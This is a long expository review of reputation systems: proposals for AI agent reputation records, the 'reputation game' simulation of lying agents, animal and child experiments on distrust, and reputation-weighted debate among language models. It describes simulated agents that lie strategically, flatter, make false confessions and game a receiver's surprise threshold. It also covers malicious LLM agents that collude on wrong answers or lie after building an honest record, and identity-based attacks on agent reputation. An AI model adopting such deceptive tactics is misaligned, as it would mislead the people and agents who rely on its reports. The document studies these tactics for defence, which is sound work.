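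The remedy is to keep separate records, as *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes for AI agents that do software work. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits, which experts checked by hand, with an 85% success rate.

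On a single score, the first agent beats the second by 92% to 87%. Chishti and colleagues propose giving each agent a "reputation card" for each kind of work that also records how rigorously the work was checked. The first agent's security card lists only ten tasks, all checked by automated scanners, so the client should choose the second agent.

This defence leaves the client with a shorter record to judge from. Under the Beta model, the standard deviation of the client's belief about the second agent is 0.04 if it counts all 80 tasks and 0.07 if it counts only the audits. An agent that moves into a new field also becomes a newcomer again, whatever it has achieved elsewhere.

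Records also lag behind events. Zhang describes sellers who take payment and send nothing, keeping a good record until the first victims realise that their goods are not coming. Holding each payment until the goods arrive prevents this, but Friedman and Resnick note that such escrow services add significant transaction costs. Sellers can also combine these methods with others, such as making small honest sales before a large fraud. Zhang reports that Kerr and Cohen used combined attacks to defeat every trust model they investigated.

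### Why trust gathers on a few agents

Even without manipulation, reputation tends to concentrate in a few agents, which makes them attractive targets. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (Pavlovic, 2008) explains this concentration with a model of a shopper who keeps a trust score for each of many shops. With probability α, she replaces the shop she trusts least with a new one and tries it. Otherwise, she picks a shop she already knows with probability proportional to its score. An honest sale adds 1 to the shop's score, and a dishonest one resets it to zero.

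A shop with a high score gets more visits and so more chances to raise its score further. In the long run, the number of shops with score n is roughly proportional to

n^−(1 + 1/c), where c ≈ (1 − α)/(1 + αγ),

and γ is the probability that a new shop deals honestly the first time. This is a power law, in which very high scores are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. Suppose the shopper tries a new shop one time in ten and half of new shops are honest. The exponent is then about −2.17, so a score ten times as high is about 150 times as rare. If this pattern held at every score, with no upper limit, the most trusted 1% of shops would hold about half of all her trust.

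If a random 1% of the shops in such a system failed, a shopper would lose about 1% of her trust on average, but an attacker that took over the most trusted 1% would control half of it. Pavlovic argues that the same process shapes public recommendations, because people who follow a recommendation and then report back add to the score behind it. He also cites evidence that unreliable merchants were more common among websites with certain trust certificates than among those without.

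The result assumes that a shop's probability of dishonesty falls quickly as its score rises. This assumption fails if many dishonest shops wait until they have a high score before cheating. Their cheating then resets so many high scores that few hubs survive, and an attacker has less to gain from any one hub. Pavlovic points out that patient cheats can therefore make the whole network less fragile.

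He recommends that users base their decisions on private records and use public recommendations only as a supplement. This limits the damage one corrupted hub can do. But a shopper who follows the advice still ends up with a few favourites of her own, because the model itself describes private trust.

### Portable records for AI agents

Proposals for AI agents combine several of these defences. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a collection of signed credentials. When an agent completes a task, the client certifies the task, the completion time and the specification met. The agent can show the certificate to later clients, who can look for evidence about the kind of work they need. As a form of dues, new agents would work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of a transaction, and gain more freedom as their records grew.

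Chishti and colleagues propose storing short cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain, a shared log that no participant can alter alone, so that a marketplace operator could not quietly delete a bad report. Neither they nor Tomašev and colleagues tested their proposals. Chishti and colleagues list basic open questions, including how to measure the rigour of a check and how an honest newcomer can get started.

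In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested part of a similar system. Each agent signs its records, a regulator keeps them in a database, and a fingerprint of every batch of 128 records goes onto a blockchain. The design includes a reputation score that gives more weight to recent behaviour and penalises agents that file false reports about others.

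Hu and colleagues also tested how well the system detected six kinds of attack in groups of agents that all ran on the same language model, Qwen3-8B. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 15.0% higher than that of one existing method and 16.6% higher than that of another. The median time to record a full batch stayed below 0.174 seconds, and 99% of batches took less than 0.323 seconds, which suggests that such record-keeping can be fast enough for practical use. They did not test whether the reputation scores predicted an agent's later conduct or withstood false reports.

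Signatures and tamper-proof logs show that the holder of a particular key sent a record and that nobody has changed it since. A signature cannot guarantee that the record is true, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and two different keys may belong to the same agent. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had tried to make identities lasting and hard to forge, rather than to show that they were distinct. Hu and colleagues rely on a certificate authority to issue identities, so their system can resist Sybil attacks only as well as that authority's checks do.

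A portable record may also end up with an agent that did not earn it. Friedman and Resnick describe a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, which weakens reputation as a sign of skill but does not destroy it. The owner of an AI agent could keep its name and replace the software behind it. A client would then need to know which version of the agent earned each certificate.

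Chishti and colleagues would also make agents deposit collateral, which they would lose for poor work. This has the same weakness as an entry fee. An agent that found a flaw in a program handling 10 million dollars might be able to keep quiet about it and steal much of the money. Collateral large enough to deter this would exclude most honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick add that a deposit, unlike a fee, requires some central authority to decide when an agent has forfeited it.

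Chishti and colleagues propose having verifiers judge the work. To guard against collusion between agents and verifiers, they suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others cross-check their verdicts. But random assignment protects the client only if the verifiers are separate agents. An attacker that owns half of the verifiers' identities will get half of the assignments.

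## A simulated society whose agents gossip about honesty

Enßlin and colleagues built the reputation game to see how liars fare in a group of agents and how they affect its other members. The agents talk only about how honest they all are. They have to rely on what they tell one another, with nobody to issue identities, collect deposits or verify anyone's work.

### The rules of the game

Each agent's honesty is fixed, but at the start no agent knows anyone's honesty, including its own. In each round, every agent starts one conversation by choosing a partner and a topic. The topic is always an agent, either a third one or one of the two talking. Both state how honest they consider that agent to be, then update their beliefs. A game usually lasts 300 rounds, in which three agents exchange 1,800 messages.

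Agents store a belief about another agent as a count of honest messages and a count of dishonest ones, and their messages take the same form. An agent with a record of 7 : 5 for another expects that agent to be honest with probability (7 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 0.57. The first agent passes on 7 : 5 if it is speaking honestly and makes up other numbers if it is lying.

Liars praise themselves and their friends and disparage their enemies. An agent counts another as a friend if the other's latest statement about it was more favourable than the median of what the others last said about it, and as an enemy if it was less favourable. Praising a friend helps the liar because listeners are then more likely to believe the friend's kind words about the liar. When a liar talks about another agent that is neither friend nor enemy, it repeats what it thinks the receiver already believes.

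Agents know when they have lied, but they can be certain that another agent has lied only when it blushes, which most agents do for 10% of their lies.

### How receivers judge a message

A receiver first estimates the probability that a message is honest, which Enßlin and colleagues call its credibility. If r is the sender's reputation with the receiver, the credibility is

r / [r + (1 − r)L],

where L is the likelihood ratio for a lie as against an honest message. A blush makes L infinite and the credibility zero. The absence of a blush multiplies L by 0.9. If the sender says something about itself that is worse than the receiver's opinion of it, the receiver treats this as a confession, so L is zero and the credibility is 1.

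Some receivers also consider how surprising the message is. They multiply L by

(π/2)(s/m)²,

where s is the message's surprise in bits and m is the median of the last ten surprises above zero. A message counts as more likely to be a lie if its surprise is above about 0.8 times this median, and as more likely to be honest if it is below. Enßlin and colleagues chose this rule for convenience and did not derive it from data. At the start of a game, m is 2.6 bits.

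Suppose a sender with a 7 : 5 record describes itself to the receiver for the first time and does not blush. It could claim a record of 23 : 1, which implies an honesty of 0.92 and carries 10.3 bits of surprise, or a record of 11 : 5, which implies 0.67 and carries 0.4 bits. The table applies the model's formulas to both claims.

| Receiver | What it considers | Credibility of 23 : 1 | Credibility of 11 : 5 |
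|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing, as it believes every message | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deaf | Reputation and blushes, but never the content | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uncritical | Reputation, blushes and confessions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Critical | The same, plus surprise | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Smart | The same, plus what the sender seems to believe and to want | Depends on earlier messages | Depends on earlier messages |

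The bold claim would raise the sender's reputation from 0.57 to 0.82 with a naive receiver but lower it to about 0.55 with a critical one. The modest claim would raise it to about 0.64 with the critical receiver. So the surprise test protects a receiver against wild exaggeration but makes small lies more believable than they would be without it.

Enßlin and colleagues compared different kinds of receivers by running the same sequence of conversations with each. The three agents, Black, Cyan and Red, were honest 97%, 80% and 27% of the time. Deaf agents soon learned how honest they themselves were by watching their own behaviour. They learned about the others slowly, from occasional blushes, but got the general tendencies right.

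Uncritical agents formed much more accurate opinions because they shared what they had noticed. Red's early boasts gave it a high reputation until it confessed to Cyan twice. Cyan repeatedly told Black about the confessions, and Red's reputation never recovered. But the group also underestimated Cyan's honesty and became too confident in that estimate. Even Cyan came to accept it, although it knew how often it had lied.

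Critical agents were slower to accept unfamiliar opinions. Black adopted Cyan's low opinion of Red after 291 messages, compared with 150 when the agents were uncritical. The surprise test therefore delayed Black's acceptance of a true warning. A receiver can easily mistake such a warning for a lie if it contradicts what the receiver believes.

### What a receiver loses when it stores a belief

After judging a message, the receiver has to combine two possible updates. If the message was honest, the receiver should add the claimed evidence to its record of the topic and one honest message to its record of the sender. If it was a lie, the receiver should ignore the claim and add one dishonest message to the sender's record. The receiver cannot store the exact mixture of these updates, so it keeps the closest single Beta curve.

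In one of Enßlin and colleagues' examples, a receiver has a record of 7 : 5 for a sender. The sender claims 23 : 1, and the receiver gives the claim a credibility of 0.57. The receiver's exact belief is then a mixture of two curves, one for 31 : 6 with a weight of 0.57 and one for 7 : 6 with a weight of 0.43. The receiver stores the closest single curve, which is 4.0 : 1.2. The sender's expected honesty is almost the same for the stored curve as for the exact mixture, at about 0.7, but the receiver's record has shrunk from the equivalent of 12 observations to about five.

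The loss is greater when the claim contradicts a long record. Suppose the receiver's record for the sender is 1 : 23, which puts the sender's honesty at 0.08, and the receiver gives the claim of 23 : 1 the same credibility. The exact belief now has one peak near zero and another near 0.5, but the receiver stores it as 0 : 6.8. The sender's reputation rises only to 0.11, but the receiver has lost most of the weight of its earlier evidence, so the next message can change its mind more easily, even though it almost completely disbelieved this one. A critical receiver would lose less because it would give the claim much less credibility.

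The agents also cannot keep track of how their opinions of different agents are connected. If Ben and Carla accuse each other of lying, a careful listener should conclude that they cannot both be honest. An agent in the game can lower its opinion of each, but it cannot remember that at least one of them must be dishonest.

These losses depend partly on how the agents compress their beliefs. The method that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence preserves the average logarithms of the sender's honesty and dishonesty, so it gives much more weight to the difference between 0.99 and 0.995 than to the difference between 0.55 and 0.555. *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022) compares it with a faster method that preserves the curve's mean and variance instead. In 100 simulations with three ordinary agents, the faster method made agents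 confidently wrong about messages more often, so the researchers rejected it. The games otherwise developed in much the same way, which suggests that the main effects do not depend on this choice.

### Why good lies are close to what the receiver believes

In an early version of the game, liars distorted their own beliefs. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* reports that this failed badly because such lies differed from the receiver's belief even more than honest messages did. In the final version, a liar starts from its estimate of the receiver's belief and adds honest messages to the count to praise the topic, or dishonest ones to harm it. It adds enough to change the receiver's mind a little without causing too much surprise.

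The modest claim of 11 : 5 is a typical lie of this kind, adding four invented honest messages to the receiver's own 7 : 5 record. If the receiver has never heard the sender on this topic, it treats all 16 observations as new and counts its own evidence twice. In later conversations it subtracts what it thinks the sender believed before, which prevents some of this double counting.

Smart receivers look for this kind of lie. They keep one estimate of what the sender believes about the topic and another of what the sender wants them to believe, based on its apparent lies. If a message is closer to the second estimate, they consider it more likely to be a lie. But they have to form both estimates from messages whose honesty is uncertain.

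A receiver cannot use a fixed threshold for surprise, because honest opinions vary more in some groups than in others. In the game, the threshold moves with the median of the last ten surprises, so a liar can raise it by repeating extreme claims. In the earlier example, a critical receiver gave the claim of 23 : 1 a credibility of 0.06. If its last ten surprises had a median of 10.3 bits, it would give the same claim a credibility of 0.49, and the sender's reputation would rise from 0.57 to about 0.67.

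The threshold can also rise without anyone planning it. Liars use their own recent surprises to decide how large their lies should be, so an agent that hears extreme opinions starts telling bigger lies. These lies raise other agents' thresholds, and those agents then tell bigger lies too. Enßlin and colleagues call the result a toxic atmosphere, in which opinions become extreme and agents can hardly tell lies from honest statements.

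### The propaganda test

Enßlin and colleagues tested how receivers respond to repeated boasting. A propagandist who never blushed told three honest agents 75 times that its record was 1,000 : 0. At the start, the sceptical receiver put the propagandist's honesty at 0.2, the undecided one at 0.5, and the trusting one at 0.8. In the first version, the receivers could not talk to one another.

Uncritical receivers quickly came to think highly of the propagandist. When the receivers were critical, the sceptical and undecided ones at first trusted it even less. After five rounds, however, its reputation began to rise, most of all with the sceptic.

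The sceptic was the most vulnerable because the claim surprised it most. By the model's formula, the first boast carried 39 bits of surprise for the sceptic, 8.5 for the undecided receiver and 6.5 for the trusting one. After five rounds, these boasts made up half of each receiver's last ten surprises. The sceptic's threshold therefore rose the furthest, and its defence against large claims weakened the most.

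The effect did not last. The receivers still thought most of the messages were lies, and once the boast contained little that was new to them, the propagandist lost its good reputation with all three. In this run the agents changed their minds again, although the paper's discussion describes them as eventually converted.

When critical receivers could honestly tell one another what they thought, the undecided and trusting ones came to trust each other and distrust the propagandist. But they and the sceptic also lost trust in each other. Without their help, the sceptic accepted the propaganda even more than it had alone, because their different opinions had raised its threshold further.

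In a final version, the sceptic was a smart receiver. Its opinion changed several times, and at one point it thought the propagandist was either very honest or very dishonest. A Beta curve can store this belief because the two peaks are at the ends of the scale. The sceptic eventually recognised the propaganda and persuaded the other two to distrust it.

Each version was run once, with no random events. The test therefore shows how repetition can defeat the surprise rule, but not how often honest discussion or a smart receiver would help.

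### How well liars do

Enßlin and colleagues compared ways of lying by simulating each of six strategies 100 times with different random numbers. Black and Cyan were ordinary agents throughout, with honesties of 0.97 and 0.80. Red had an honesty of 0.14 as an ordinary agent and always lied under the other strategies.

| Red's strategy | What Red does | Red's average reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chooses partners and topics at random | About 0.20 |
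| Deceptive | Always lies | About 0.40 |
| Clever | Always lies and is a smart receiver | About 0.40 |
| Manipulative | Is clever and flatters agents, especially those it thinks dishonest | Highest of the six |
| Dominant | Is clever and talks mostly about itself, especially to agents it thinks honest | About 0.40 |
| Destructive | Is clever, never blushes and runs down its enemies, especially to agents it thinks honest | About 0.45 |

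Red doubled its average reputation by always lying. When it was sometimes honest, it occasionally admitted how dishonest it was, and receivers always believed these confessions. When it always lied, it blushed more often but never confessed.

Constant lying also made Black's and Cyan's opinions of themselves more accurate, because most lies repeated what they already believed with only a small change.

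Under the destructive strategy, Red gained an advantage by ruining other agents' reputations. It seldom reached the top of the scale, but it was often the most respected agent in the group because the others had fallen so low. Its average reputation slowly declined during the game.

### Flattery and self-praise

The manipulative agent, Red, always talks about its conversation partner and says that the partner is more honest than the partner thinks. In the simulations, this flattery made Black and Cyan think they were more honest than they were. It also won Red friends, who praised Red when they lied. Red chose partners with poor reputations because dishonest friends lie more often and so have more chances to praise it.

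Black and Cyan came to regard each other as permanent enemies, partly because of how the game defines friendship. With only three agents, each compares the other two and treats the one that speaks less favourably of it as an enemy, even if that agent's opinion is kind. Real flatterers may also set their victims against one another, but in this model the rule makes that result very likely.

Self-praise is riskier because an agent that often talks about itself but sometimes tells the truth makes more confessions, so others learn sooner how honest it really is. The dominant strategy avoids this problem by always lying. It was ten times as likely as the clever strategy, and twice as likely as the manipulative one, to give Red a reputation above 0.95. But it also failed often, so Red's average reputation was no higher than with the clever strategy.

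The two papers describe Red's success differently. According to *A Reputation Game Simulation*, opinions of Red froze in about half the runs before it could gain a high reputation. Red reached a top reputation in about one fifth of the other half, or about 10% of all runs. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* says that the dominant agent achieved "quite high reputations" in about half the runs and rather low ones in the others. Both statements could be true if many runs ended with a high reputation below the top, but neither paper defines the levels clearly enough to check.

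### Liars who believe themselves and honest agents nobody believes

A dominant agent lies in every message and knows it, yet it can come to believe that it is honest, because each lie adds only one observation to its record of itself, while a message from someone else can add hundreds. An agent that has told 100 lies should have a record of 0 honest statements and 100 lies, which gives an estimated honesty of about 0.01. If it accepts a message that credits it with 300 honest statements, its record becomes 300 honest statements and 100 lies, and the estimate rises to 0.75.

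A critical or smart agent would normally reject praise that differs so much from what it knows about itself. But a successful dominant agent keeps asking respected agents about itself, and they keep repeating its own propaganda. These surprising messages raise its surprise threshold until it starts to believe the praise.

*Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* describes one such run. Red first convinced Black, the most honest and most respected agent, who then helped convince Cyan. By about the 250th message, Red had the best reputation in the group but still had a low opinion of itself. Its threshold rose, its lies became more extreme, and the other agents' lies grew too. At times between the 750th and 1,250th messages, Black's reputation was close to zero. Once Red came to share the group's high opinion of it, its threshold fell and opinions settled, with Red still the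 most respected agent.

Black often had a worse reputation than it deserved. When Red was ordinary, Black told the truth 97% of the time, but its average reputation over the 100 runs was about 0.65. Cyan was less honest but averaged about 0.70. In individual runs, Black's reputation was most often near either 0.93, which was roughly what it deserved, or 0.33.

An honest agent reports its own belief even when the group disagrees, whereas a liar adapts its message to each receiver. If Black's opinions differ from the group's, critical receivers take its messages for lies. They give its later messages less weight, so Black cannot easily persuade them that the group is wrong. Receivers who use the surprise test can therefore discount an agent's messages because of the independence that would make its evidence most useful.

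Very large swings in opinion can help an honest agent that has already lost its reputation. When opinions swing this much, everyone's surprise threshold is high, so receivers are more willing to accept an unusual view. Enßlin and colleagues found this pattern in the three-agent runs, and also found that Red's reputation tended to be higher in more turbulent groups. They saw neither pattern with four or five agents.

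### Larger groups

In the games with four and five agents, Enßlin and colleagues added ordinary agents that were honest 31% and 35% of the time. Red still benefited from its special strategies, but less than in a group of three. The destructive strategy now gave Red the highest average reputation, while the manipulative and dominant strategies were still better at bringing it to the very top.

The reputations of the dishonest agents tended to rise and fall together. These agents found it easier to stay friends, and the confusion that one liar caused helped the others' lies to be believed. Enßlin and colleagues call this deception symbiosis. However, each extra agent was mostly dishonest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger group from the effect of more liars.

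Kainz and colleagues simulated 50 ordinary agents whose honesty values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Agents could talk in pairs or send one message to several others, and they preferred partners they already knew or considered friends. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 300 rounds each. Despite the size of the group, agents typically had at least 100 conversations with only three or four others.

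On average, the group underrated honest agents and overrated dishonest ones. Deception is one reason, and another is that the Beta curve starts at 0.5 and needs many observations to approach either end. After correctly judging eight messages from the same agent, a receiver will put that agent's honesty at 0.90 if the agent never lies and at 0.10 if it always lies. In a large group, most agents know little about most others, so their opinions stay closer to 0.5.

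Kainz and colleagues also found that a false image could boost an agent's reputation and that agents who hid their opinions could become influential traders of information. The ways agents came to agree with others were quite different from the ways they became well informed, so agreement is a poor measure of how much a group has learned.

### A liar that predicts the receiver's reaction

The agents described so far lie at random, with a probability set by their fixed honesty. In *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation*, Sigler, Kainz and colleagues (2023) replaced one of three agents with a more calculating one that has a second-order theory of mind, meaning it tracks both what the others believe and what they think about one another's beliefs.

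Before speaking, this agent imagines how the receiver would react to four possible messages: its honest opinion, a favourable lie, an unfavourable lie, and a statement that matches what it thinks the receiver already believes. It calculates the reputation it would have after each one, allowing for the 10% chance of blushing if it lies. If the topic is a third agent, it also considers what that agent might later tell the receiver about it. It then sends the message with the best expected result.

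In 100 simulations of 300 rounds, the calculating agent told the truth in only about 14% of its conversations, but the others thought it was honest about half the time. An ordinary agent that told the truth that rarely would end up with a reputation close to its true honesty. The calculating agent's reputation sometimes nearly reached the top of the scale, but sometimes the agent exposed itself and failed completely.

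The deceptive agent's success depended strongly on how accurately it understood the other agents' beliefs. A lie usually works better than the truth only if it is very close to what the receiver believes, and the agent's estimates were often wrong by more than that margin. Receivers whose opinions are harder to guess may therefore be harder to deceive.

The agent also discovered that it could make false confessions. Receivers assume that people never lie to their own disadvantage, but this rule stops working once a liar knows that receivers rely on it. Suppose a receiver's record for the agent is 7 : 5, and the agent has previously claimed the same record. If it now claims 7 : 5.1, this is slightly worse than the receiver's opinion, so the receiver treats the statement as certainly honest. The receiver adds one honest message and 0.1 dishonest ones, and the agent's reputation rises from 0.57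 to 0.60.

Sigler and colleagues prevented the agent from deceiving itself about its own honesty by making it ignore what others said about it. It could still deceive itself about other agents, because if it persuaded one agent of something false about another, it might later hear the claim from someone else and believe it.

### How much the model can establish

The game shows that agents can behave in these ways under a particular set of rules, and Enßlin and colleagues present their numerical results as possible scenarios. They chose the strategies by hand and kept them fixed, so the results do not show which strategies would survive if every agent could adapt. The outcome also depends on the size of the lies, since liars gained better reputations when they told smaller lies than those in the published simulations.

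Deception is also unusually hard to detect in the simulation because agents talk only about honesty, and no outcome ever shows whether their statements are true. In most real settings, receivers can eventually check some claims about the world. They may also allow for honest mistakes, whereas the simulated agents ignore the possibility that a sincere speaker is misinformed. But real receivers seldom have a sign of deception as reliable as the simulated blush, which never appears on an honest agent.

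When Enßlin and colleagues ran the same simulations on different computers, tiny differences in rounding visibly changed some runs after about 1,000 messages, but they found no significant effect on the statistics. The averages over 100 runs are therefore better evidence than any single run in which a liar gains a good reputation or an honest agent loses one.

The resemblance to human psychology is even weaker evidence. Enßlin and colleagues designed three of the strategies to resemble behaviour associated with Machiavellian, narcissistic and sociopathic people, then compared the effects they observed with gaslighting, self-deception and toxic groups. They therefore built in some of the similarity, and they did not fit the model to data on people or use it to make testable predictions.

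They also suggest measuring an agent's power by how far its reputation exceeds its honesty. On that measure, a perfectly honest agent can have no power, however many others believe it. The claim that honest agents are rarely powerful therefore follows partly from the definition.

The finding that the surprise threshold is weak is easier to generalize, because the weakness follows from a simple rule. If a receiver learns what counts as surprising from messages it has not checked, anyone who sends enough of those messages can change its standard. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* argues that any agent that communicates with others needs some such adjustable scale. But a receiver could set the scale using only messages it has confirmed to be true, and a system like TRAVOS, which judges advisers by outcomes, does not need a surprise threshold.

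## Whether animals, people and language models discount unreliable senders

The agents in the reputation game discount doubtful messages because Enßlin and colleagues programmed them to. Experiments show that monkeys and children also sometimes stop relying on a sender that has misled them. Receivers differ in how narrowly they direct their distrust and in which misleading messages they still believe. With language models, it also matters whether a designer supplies the reputation or the models must judge one another.

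### Monkeys, marmots and drongos

Biologists have long debated whether animal signals mainly inform receivers or manipulate them. If manipulation is common, natural selection should favour sceptical receivers. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested this idea by playing recorded calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya, and published the results in 1988.

Vervet monkeys have two different-sounding calls for the presence of another group. In about 45% of encounters between groups, they give only a wrr. In more aggressive encounters, females often give a chutter. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr to another member of its group when no rival group was near, and the listener gradually stopped reacting. They then played the same caller's chutter, and the listener largely ignored that too.

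Listeners reacted normally if the chutter came from a different monkey. They also still responded to a caller's eagle alarm after a series of false leopard alarms from that caller. The distrust therefore applied to one sender on one subject, and Teacy and colleagues recommend that software agents keep their records the same way. Because the distrust carried over from the wrr to the chutter, the monkeys seem to have compared the calls' meanings as well as their sounds.

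The experiment does not show that vervets think of a caller as dishonest. A monkey that had only learned that one companion's calls about other groups predict nothing would behave the same way and be just as well protected. The callers had done nothing wrong, since the false alarms came from a loudspeaker. This means that if receivers identify senders by voice, anyone who can copy a voice can ruin its owner's reputation.

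Distrust can also make a receiver check more carefully for danger. Blumstein, Verneyre and Daniel (2004) played alarm calls to yellow-bellied marmots, a kind of large ground squirrel, and found that the marmots responded more strongly to less reliable callers than to reliable ones. They suggest that a marmot spends more time checking for itself when it cannot rely on the caller. This makes sense when ignoring a true alarm could be fatal, even though checking takes time.

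The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls to scare other animals away from their food, which it then steals. It gets around its victims' distrust by changing calls. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) found that drongos often changed to a different alarm call, sometimes one copied from another species, when the previous call had failed. When the researchers played recorded calls to pied babblers, a frequent victim, the babblers' response faded if the same call was repeated but not if the call changed. Drongos thus gain much of the benefit of whitewashing without hiding their identity.

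### Children keep track of mistakes

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds use a speaker's past accuracy to decide whether to trust them. The children watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The adults then gave conflicting names to objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently identify which adult had been right or wrong preferred the accurate adult's new names. The other children showed no clear preference.

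A follow-up by Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied how often each adult was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult even when one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one adult had made no mistakes. Three-year-olds therefore seem to notice whether someone has made a mistake, while four-year-olds begin to compare how many mistakes people make, as a receiver using a Beta distribution would. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that the preference could last for a week.

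Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 88 experiments on children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable speakers, and a similar preference for speakers with attractive social traits, such as being kind or familiar. When the more knowledgeable speaker had less attractive traits, children of four and over still tended to prefer that speaker, but three-year-olds did not.

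In most of these experiments, two speakers contradict each other in front of the child, which makes them easy to compare. Jaswal and colleagues (2010) tested three-year-olds with a single speaker, an adult who hid a sticker and told the child the wrong location. The children kept searching where she said, however often she misled them. When the adult instead silently marked the wrong place with an arrow, children soon learned to look in the other place.

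The arrow and the spoken lie carried the same information, since both always indicated the wrong place. The children could learn to reverse a misleading signal, but did not when it was spoken. The adults in Schulz and colleagues' second experiment had a milder version of this difficulty, since they mostly ignored contrary advice rather than reversing it.

Being wrong about the names of objects is also different from lying. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. But children did not recognise that a statement by someone described as a liar was false until about the age of four, so a friendly liar is particularly likely to mislead a three-year-old. Children's understanding of an intention to deceive continued to improve between the ages of about four and six.

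### Whether adults believe first and doubt later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that adults are more credulous than they seem. He adopted the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Rejecting the statement is a separate step that requires effort, so a tired or distracted listener may continue to believe it.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) taught people what they said were Hopi words, in sentences such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, a signal indicated whether it was true or false. On some trials, participants also had to respond to a tone while taking in the signal. They later remembered 33% of the false sentences as true when they had been interrupted, compared with 21% when they had not. Interruptions did not increase the share of true sentences remembered as false.

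In Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), participants read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, then recommended prison sentences. Those who had to do another task while reading recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about six when they made it look less serious. Those who could concentrate recommended about seven and six years, respectively. All of them knew that red text was false, so identifying a bad source does not always prevent it from influencing a decision.

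In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people are not gullible by default. If senders deceived receivers so often that listening did more harm than good, receivers would evolve to stop listening, and communication would collapse. Humans still rely heavily on communication, which suggests that they have ways of checking both the source of a message and its content. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to that of pedestrians on a busy street, who trust one another not to collide but still notice when someone veers towards them.

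They also question how much Gilbert's results show about ordinary conversation, since participants had no background knowledge to check a sentence about a monishna against and no reason to care whether it was true. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the 2010 paper, extends the argument to propaganda, advertising and rumour. He argues that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail when they conflict with what people already believe, and that many people who repeat a false rumour do not act as if it were true.

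The two accounts make different predictions about a listener who is interrupted after hearing something implausible. If belief comes first, the listener should end up believing it. In a preregistered study, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with sentences that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible sentences, which interrupted participants tended to treat as false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) had also found that people could reject false statements quickly and with little effort when they had relevant background knowledge.

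These results are strong evidence against the claim that understanding a statement always leads to believing it. Gilbert's account still describes what happens when listeners know little about the subject and have no reason to find a claim odd. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that statements labelled false affected people's memory and judgement even when nothing distracted them. Like the simulated agents' surprise test, vigilance based on plausibility also lets through lies that fit what the receiver already thinks.

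A speaker's manner gives people little help in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with 24,483 judges, who on average correctly judged 61% of true statements to be honest and 47% of lies to be deceptive. They took the other 53% of lies to be honest, so a judgement that someone seems honest has a likelihood ratio of 0.61/0.53 = 1.15. A receiver that starts at even odds should therefore raise the probability that the statement is honest only to 0.54. The absence of a blush in the reputation game is about equally weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.11.

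Mercier accepts that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. He thinks they protect themselves mainly by considering whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker has good reasons for it, and whether the speaker has been right before and shares their interests. But a receiver can use a speaker's record only while it remembers who the speaker was.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to sources the students considered trustworthy or untrustworthy. One article, on whether atomic submarines were practical, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed far more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. One explanation is that people still remembered the claim but no longer connected it with its source. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) reviewed later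 experiments on this effect and found that it was stronger when people read the message before learning that its source was unreliable. A warning given beforehand is therefore likely to protect people for longer.

### Reputation scores imposed on language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can discount unreliable sources in two ways. A designer can calculate reputation scores and build them into the system, or the models can assess one another's reliability themselves. Success with a built-in score does not show that the models can identify unreliable sources without it.

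In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question and may discuss it before a program combines their answers. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a program that gives more weight to agents with better reputations. Without access to the correct answers, the program estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the other answers and the assessment of a small language model trained to recognise mistakes. It combines this estimate with the agent's past quality and any earlier suspicious behaviour. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that several copies of one model do not count as independent sources.

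Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. The agents ran on seven models (Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Flash, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax). They were given 100 difficult maths problems, 100 programming tasks and 100 short texts to label by emotion. In some attacks, the malicious agents agreed on one wrong answer. In others, they answered honestly for the first 30 tasks and then began to lie. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four kinds of group and, for the attacks, over 112 conditions.

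| How the program combines answers | Maths, no attack | Maths, under attack | Programming, no attack | Programming, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Beta reputation system | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |
| EigenTrust, adapted | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 |
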